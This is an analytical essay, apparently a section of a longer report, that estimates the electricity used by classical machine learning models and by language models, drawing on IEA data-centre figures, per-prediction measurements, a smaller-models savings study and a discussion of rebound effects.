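Labelling examples takes energy too. If an official spent a minute on each of the 189 training comments in the German test, using a laptop that draws 30 watts, the labelling would take about 95 watt-hours. Qwen 2.5 72B used 0.26 watt-hours per comment, so it would use less energy than the labelling alone if there were fewer than about 370 comments to sort. The agency would still need some labelled comments to check the model's answers, and at that scale both totals are less than 0.1 kWh.

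When there are many texts and no labels, a language model can label a sample, and a small model can be trained on those labels. At 0.26 watt-hours per text, labelling 10,000 texts with the language model would take 2.6 kWh, while labelling a million would take 260 kWh. The small model would reproduce some of the large one's mistakes. *Text2Graph* (2025) describes a method of this kind, in which a language model labels some of the documents and a neural network extends the labels to the rest. On AG News, having the language model label more of the documents raised performance by about 0.02 but more than quadrupled energy use.

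A company that does have labels can use a cascade like the one for handwritten digits. Sada and colleagues built one with naive Bayes in front of a language model. On AG News, sending 24% of the articles to the language model gave 89.6% accuracy, slightly better than either model alone. On Amazon reviews, they had to send 68% to match the language model's accuracy, or 43% to come within 0.6 points of it. On 20 Newsgroups, the language model did not improve accuracy. Since naive Bayes uses so little energy, the share of energy saved is roughly the share of texts it classifies without the language model, provided that the language model's hardware does other work in the meantime.

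Where the large model is more accurate, its extra energy can be divided by the extra correct answers:

energy per extra correct answer = (E(large) − E(small)) / (accuracy(large) − accuracy(small))

In the tests by Zschache and Hartwig, Llama 3.1 70B used about 3.4 watt-hours for each additional news article it classified correctly. On Yelp, the smaller Qwen model used 0.13 watt-hours for each additional correct rating compared with logistic regression. The larger Qwen model used another 2.1 watt-hours for each additional correct rating compared with the smaller one.

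Whether that is a good use of energy depends on how much energy a mistake uses. If an official needs ten minutes on a 30-watt laptop to find and redirect a misfiled document, each mistake uses 5 watt-hours, so even spending the 3.4 watt-hours would save energy overall. If nobody ever acts on the label, avoiding a mistake saves no energy.

Wegmeth and colleagues point out that someone who gets a poor film recommendation just picks another film, but a poor recommendation from a clothing shop can lead to a delivery and a return. A shop could therefore justify a model that uses far more electricity if the model prevented enough returns. To find out, the shop would have to count returns under each model, because a better ranking score doesn't guarantee fewer returns.

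## What everyday models add up to

The closest figures to a worldwide total for machine learning are those for data centres. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity.

Data centres used 17% more electricity that year, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more. The IEA calls a data centre AI-focused if it has many servers with accelerators for training and running AI models. The 2030 figures below follow the central projection in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026). The 2025 split comes from Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, which draws on IEA data.

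| Data centres | 2025 (TWh) | 2030, projected (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 155 | 465 |
| Other | 330 | 485 |
| Total | 485 | 950 |

On these figures, AI-focused data centres account for two thirds of the growth to 2030. Their share was even larger in 2025, when their energy use rose 50% to 155 TWh. That is an increase of about 52 TWh, out of roughly 70 TWh for all data centres. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer IEA scenario, based on governments' stated policies, in which the 2030 total is roughly 1,000 TWh.

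### Why the totals don't isolate classical algorithms

The IEA builds its estimates from shipments of servers, so it can separate types of hardware but not types of algorithm. In the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), servers with accelerators account for almost half of the growth in data-centre electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and conventional servers for about 20%. Cooling and other equipment make up the rest. A bank's gradient-boosted trees probably run on conventional servers, but so do its email, its website and its payment records. Small neural networks can also run on these servers. Models on phones, laptops and factory machines don't appear in the totals.

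The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) comes closer to a split by type of model. It cites estimates that AI accounts for between 10% and 28% of data centres' energy use, mostly because of generative AI, which produces text and images. Data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, so AI's share would be between 42 and 116 TWh. But the report gives no figure for non-generative AI, which would include neural recommenders and image recognition as well as classical algorithms. None of these figures supports a sound estimate for classical algorithms alone. Subtracting one from another doesn't help, because the uncertainty of about 75 TWh could easily exceed the total energy that classical algorithms use.

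Google used 18.3 TWh of electricity in 2021, before the chatbot boom, and 10–15% of it, or 1.8 to 2.7 TWh, went to AI, according to *Carbon Footprint Evaluation of Code Generation through LLM as a Service* (2025). Much of that presumably went to services such as search and translation, so routine prediction at a very large company can use terawatt-hours. However, most of Google's machine learning ran on specialised chips that suit neural networks, so this is weak evidence about decision trees.

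### Counting predictions

ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and people make roughly 10 billion internet searches a day, according to figures that the IEA cites. Everyday models could make far more predictions than that, because a single click can set off many of them. If search engines scored 100 candidate pages for each search, they would make a trillion predictions a day. The Amazon book collection described earlier has about 16 billion possible pairs of users and books. A recommender that scored every pair in this one collection once a night would make a trillion predictions in about two months.

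Surveys of data scientists can't settle the question, because they count people rather than predictions. Of two respondents who use logistic regression, one might score a few hundred patients a month and the other every visitor to a large website. Download counts for software such as scikit-learn have the same weakness, since one copy can serve every model in a bank. Only company inventories like those suggested earlier could supply the number of predictions.

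### A trillion predictions a day

A rough calculation can still show whether the number matters. Assume that everyday models make a trillion predictions a day, or about 120 for every person on Earth. Their annual energy use is then

E(year) = E(prediction) × 10¹² × 365

The table applies this to four measured or cited values. The decision tree value, 0.13 microwatt-hours for about 360 images of handwritten digits, comes from Cruciani and Verdecchia. The value for gradient-boosted trees is the upper limit that Pham and colleagues cite. The other two come from Zschache and Hartwig's text classification tests on public comments and on news.

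| Model | Energy per prediction (Wh) | Energy per year | Share of data-centre use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.00000000036 | 0.13 MWh | 0.00000003% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.00001 | 3.65 GWh | 0.0008% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.0006 | 0.23 TWh | 0.05% |
| Language model with 70 billion parameters | 0.17 | 62 TWh | 13% |

A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kWh. The decision tree's worldwide total is about 132 kWh. Four companies that each repeated the XGBoost search described earlier once a week would together use more than that in a year.

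In the top two rows, the boosted trees use almost 28,000 times as much energy as the single tree, but the 100-tree model described earlier makes at most 600 comparisons per case, only 120 times as many as this tree. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects how researchers obtained the figures. The single tree classified 360 images in one batch, so the software overhead was shared across all of them, and the figure for boosted trees is an upper limit. A decision tree that scores payments one at a time would use far more energy per case than the table shows, though still very little.

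The language model's total is equivalent to 40% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. It assumes a trillion texts a day, 400 times ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, so it is not an estimate of current use. In a similar calculation with more realistic numbers, the IEA finds that ten billion queries a day at 1 watt-hour each, which it considers generous, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of data-centre use.

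Such calculations depend heavily on the energy assumed for each query. *Carbon Footprint Evaluation of Code Generation through LLM as a Service* cites an earlier estimate that adding generative AI to every Google search would use 29.3 TWh a year. Even if Google handled all 10 billion daily searches, that would be about 8 watt-hours per search, eight times the IEA's generous figure and more than 30 times Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt.

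### Data, idle servers and retraining

The energy figures for small models cover little more than the prediction itself. A fraud model, for example, also needs another program to fetch the customer's recent payments from storage. Even studies of energy use often omit this work. *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (2025) counts the power used by the processor, graphics card and memory but leaves out data exchange and processing, though it acknowledges that they play a significant role.

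The next table gives rough values for three omissions, all at a trillion predictions a day. The assumptions come from the round figures in the fraud example and the desktop computer that idled at 66 watts.

| Omitted energy | Assumption | GWh per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching data | 1 joule per prediction | 101 |
| Idle servers | One 66-watt server per million predictions a day | 578 |
| Tuning and retraining | A million models, each repeating a 0.73 kWh search every week | 38 |

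Together these come to 717 GWh, almost 200 times what the boosted trees use to make the predictions. The total is only about 0.15% of data-centre electricity use, but any of the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The total depends most on how many predictions each server handles. If each handled only 10,000 a day, idle power alone would account for 58 TWh, close to the language model's total. That would require 100 million servers running only small models, which is hard to believe because small models usually share a machine with other software. A shared server would still draw much of its idle power if the owner deleted the model, and there is no obvious way to divide that power between the model and the other software.

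Counting this omitted energy can also narrow the gap between small and large models. The language model in the table uses about 17,000 times as much energy per prediction as the boosted trees. If both need an extra joule to fetch the same data, the ratio falls to about 590. Idle hardware accounted for only 10% of the energy of a Gemini prompt at Google, but it could account for nearly all the energy used by a small model on a little-used server.

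At low volumes, tuning can make XGBoost use more energy than the language model. One XGBoost tuning search uses as much energy as about 4,300 classifications by the language model. A company that repeated the search every week and made 500 predictions a day would use less energy with the language model, provided other customers kept the model's hardware busy. It could also save energy by tuning XGBoost less often.

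Loading a model into memory also takes energy. Cruciani and Verdecchia point out that this can cancel the benefit of choosing a small model if the computer has to load it for each request. Keeping several models in memory avoids the loading delay but uses power continuously. A company that combines models also has to monitor, update and retest each of them as its data change.

### Number and substitution

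The calculation weakens the argument that everyday models matter because there are so many of them. Boosted trees would have to make about 1,300 trillion predictions a day, or some 160,000 per person, for predictions alone to use 1% of data-centre electricity. Weekly XGBoost searches would use 1% only if companies maintained about 128 million separate models. Both numbers seem unlikely, although they are possible if software makes most of the predictions for other software.

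The argument is stronger for small neural networks, which can use much more energy per prediction, and for servers that companies keep running mainly for one model. In both cases, the useful thing to measure is the whole service. A bank would learn much more about its electricity bill by counting the servers that exist only to run models, and checking how busy they are, than by precisely metering one prediction.

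Substituting one kind of model for another can matter at far lower volumes. If companies sent 1% of the trillion daily predictions to the language model, those calls would use 0.62 TWh a year. That is 170 times what boosted trees would use for the full trillion, and nearly as much as the small models would use with the three omissions included. Moving suitable calls to a small model would save almost all of that energy.

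The amount of electricity companies could save today depends on how many of their calls to language models are routine sorting or scoring, which technology companies don't disclose. The IEA notes that none of the companies publishing energy per query has shown how its planned computing capacity will be divided between training, video, agents and other work. It also says that competition and users' expectations tend to favour models more capable than a task requires. That supports the argument that simpler models could replace some of these calls, but the IEA doesn't estimate how much electricity the excess capability uses.

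### An estimate of what smaller models could save

*Small is Sufficient* estimates that choosing smaller models would cut AI's energy use by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh worldwide in 2025. The researchers began with the tasks whose models people had downloaded more than 100 million times from Hugging Face. These tasks, which include generating text, recognising speech and classifying images, account for about 97% of the site's downloads.

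For each task, the researchers compared models' benchmark scores and sizes, then picked the best-performing model and an "energy-efficient" one that scored nearly as well with far fewer parameters. For text generation, the best model had 73 billion parameters and the efficient one had 8 billion. Their rounded scores were the same, but the larger model used about 4.4 times as much energy.

They measured energy with CarbonTracker where they could. Its readings differed from those of a power meter by 3.4% on average. For models that were too large to run or too numerous to test, they estimated energy from the number of parameters, using a curve of the form

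E = a × (parameters)ᵇ

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the measured models. They then supposed that everyone using a model larger than the efficient one switched to it, while people using smaller models stayed where they were. Downloads served as the measure of how many people used each model, and web visits did the same for models that people reach through a company's website.

Switching from the best model to the efficient one uses 65.8% less energy on average and lowers scores by 3.9%. The estimated worldwide saving is only 27.8% because many people already use fairly small models. That worldwide switch would raise average scores by 4%, since some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient choice. Savings by task range from 1% to 98%, with speech recognition and time series forecasting both above 80%.

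The researchers converted the percentage to terawatt-hours by applying it to estimates of data-centre energy use from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A saving of 31.9 TWh implies a starting total of about 115 TWh. The percentage covers only inference, so if inference accounts for 60% of AI's energy use, as the researchers assume for American data centres, total AI energy use would fall by about 17%.

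A bigger weakness is that the study weights each task's percentage saving by its downloads, not by its energy use. Suppose two tasks have equal downloads, but one uses 99 units of energy and the other uses 1. Saving 1% on the first and 80% on the second gives an average of 40.5%, but total energy use falls by only 1.8%. The 27.8% could therefore be far too high or far too low.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a model downloaded once may be run once by a student or a billion times by a company. Most classical models never appear on Hugging Face, because companies train them on their own data with general-purpose libraries. The study's only task on tables of data is time series forecasting, and both models chosen for it are neural networks. The efficient one has 616,000 parameters and uses about a fourteenth as much energy as the best-performing one, which has 14 million.

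Leaving out the energy that classical models use probably makes little difference. Even at a trillion predictions a day, the boosted trees would add only 0.003% to the 115 TWh. It could matter more that classical models are left out as replacements for larger ones. For classifying text, the study's efficient model is a neural network with 435 million parameters, but most Hugging Face users choose BERT, which is smaller. The method therefore counts no saving from moving those users to a still smaller model. Logistic regression or naive Bayes might classify some of their texts well enough, but the study can't show how often.

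### When cheaper prediction leads to more of it

All of these savings assume that people make the same number of predictions afterwards. In a rebound, a task becomes cheaper, people do more of it, and some of the expected saving disappears. Total energy use is the number of predictions N multiplied by the energy of each one, e. If e falls from e₁ to e₂, the saving disappears completely once

N₂ / N₁ = e₁ / e₂

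A 27.8% cut leaves 72.2% of the energy per prediction, so a 39% increase in predictions would cancel the saving. Moving a classification task from the 70-billion-parameter model to boosted trees cuts its energy use by a factor of 17,000, so the company would have to classify 17,000 times as many texts to use as much energy as before. A full rebound is therefore plausible after a modest efficiency gain in a popular service, but very unlikely when a company replaces a large model with a small one for a fixed job such as sorting its own mail.

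Recent growth in AI's electricity use fits a strong rebound among large models. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to the same mix of tasks, each using a tenth of the energy, the number of tasks would have grown 15-fold. Major providers reported only three times as many active users. People may well have made more requests each, but the mix of tasks also changed, and some of the electricity went to training. Generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and agents and reasoning models also use much more.

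The IEA attributes part of the growth in AI use to efficiency, which lowers costs and makes AI tools more accessible. But people would probably have used AI more in 2025 even if its energy efficiency had not improved, because the models became more capable. Separating the two causes would require knowing how much customers respond to price alone. The IEA's projections don't separate them. Its High Efficiency Case, which includes choosing models of a suitable size, lowers data-centre electricity use in 2035 by more than 15%, but it assumes the same demand for AI as the central projection, so it leaves out any extra use that the lower cost would cause.

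Further efficiency gains would probably cause little rebound among classical models, because their electricity already costs so little. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for a trillion predictions would cost about $1,000 with boosted trees and $17 million with the language model. Saving $500 on boosted trees would hardly persuade anyone to make more predictions, but halving the language model's electricity cost might lead many companies to use language models for jobs they couldn't previously afford.

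Small models could still cause a rebound by making new devices practical. The IEA expects vehicles, robots and industrial equipment to run more AI outside data centres, and warns that even efficient models could use substantial electricity in total because of the number of devices. If an always-on model added a tenth of a watt to each of a billion devices, they would use about 0.88 TWh more a year, or 240 times the energy of the trillion daily predictions by boosted trees. Sensors and processors that have to stay on might use most of that, and none of it would appear in data-centre totals.
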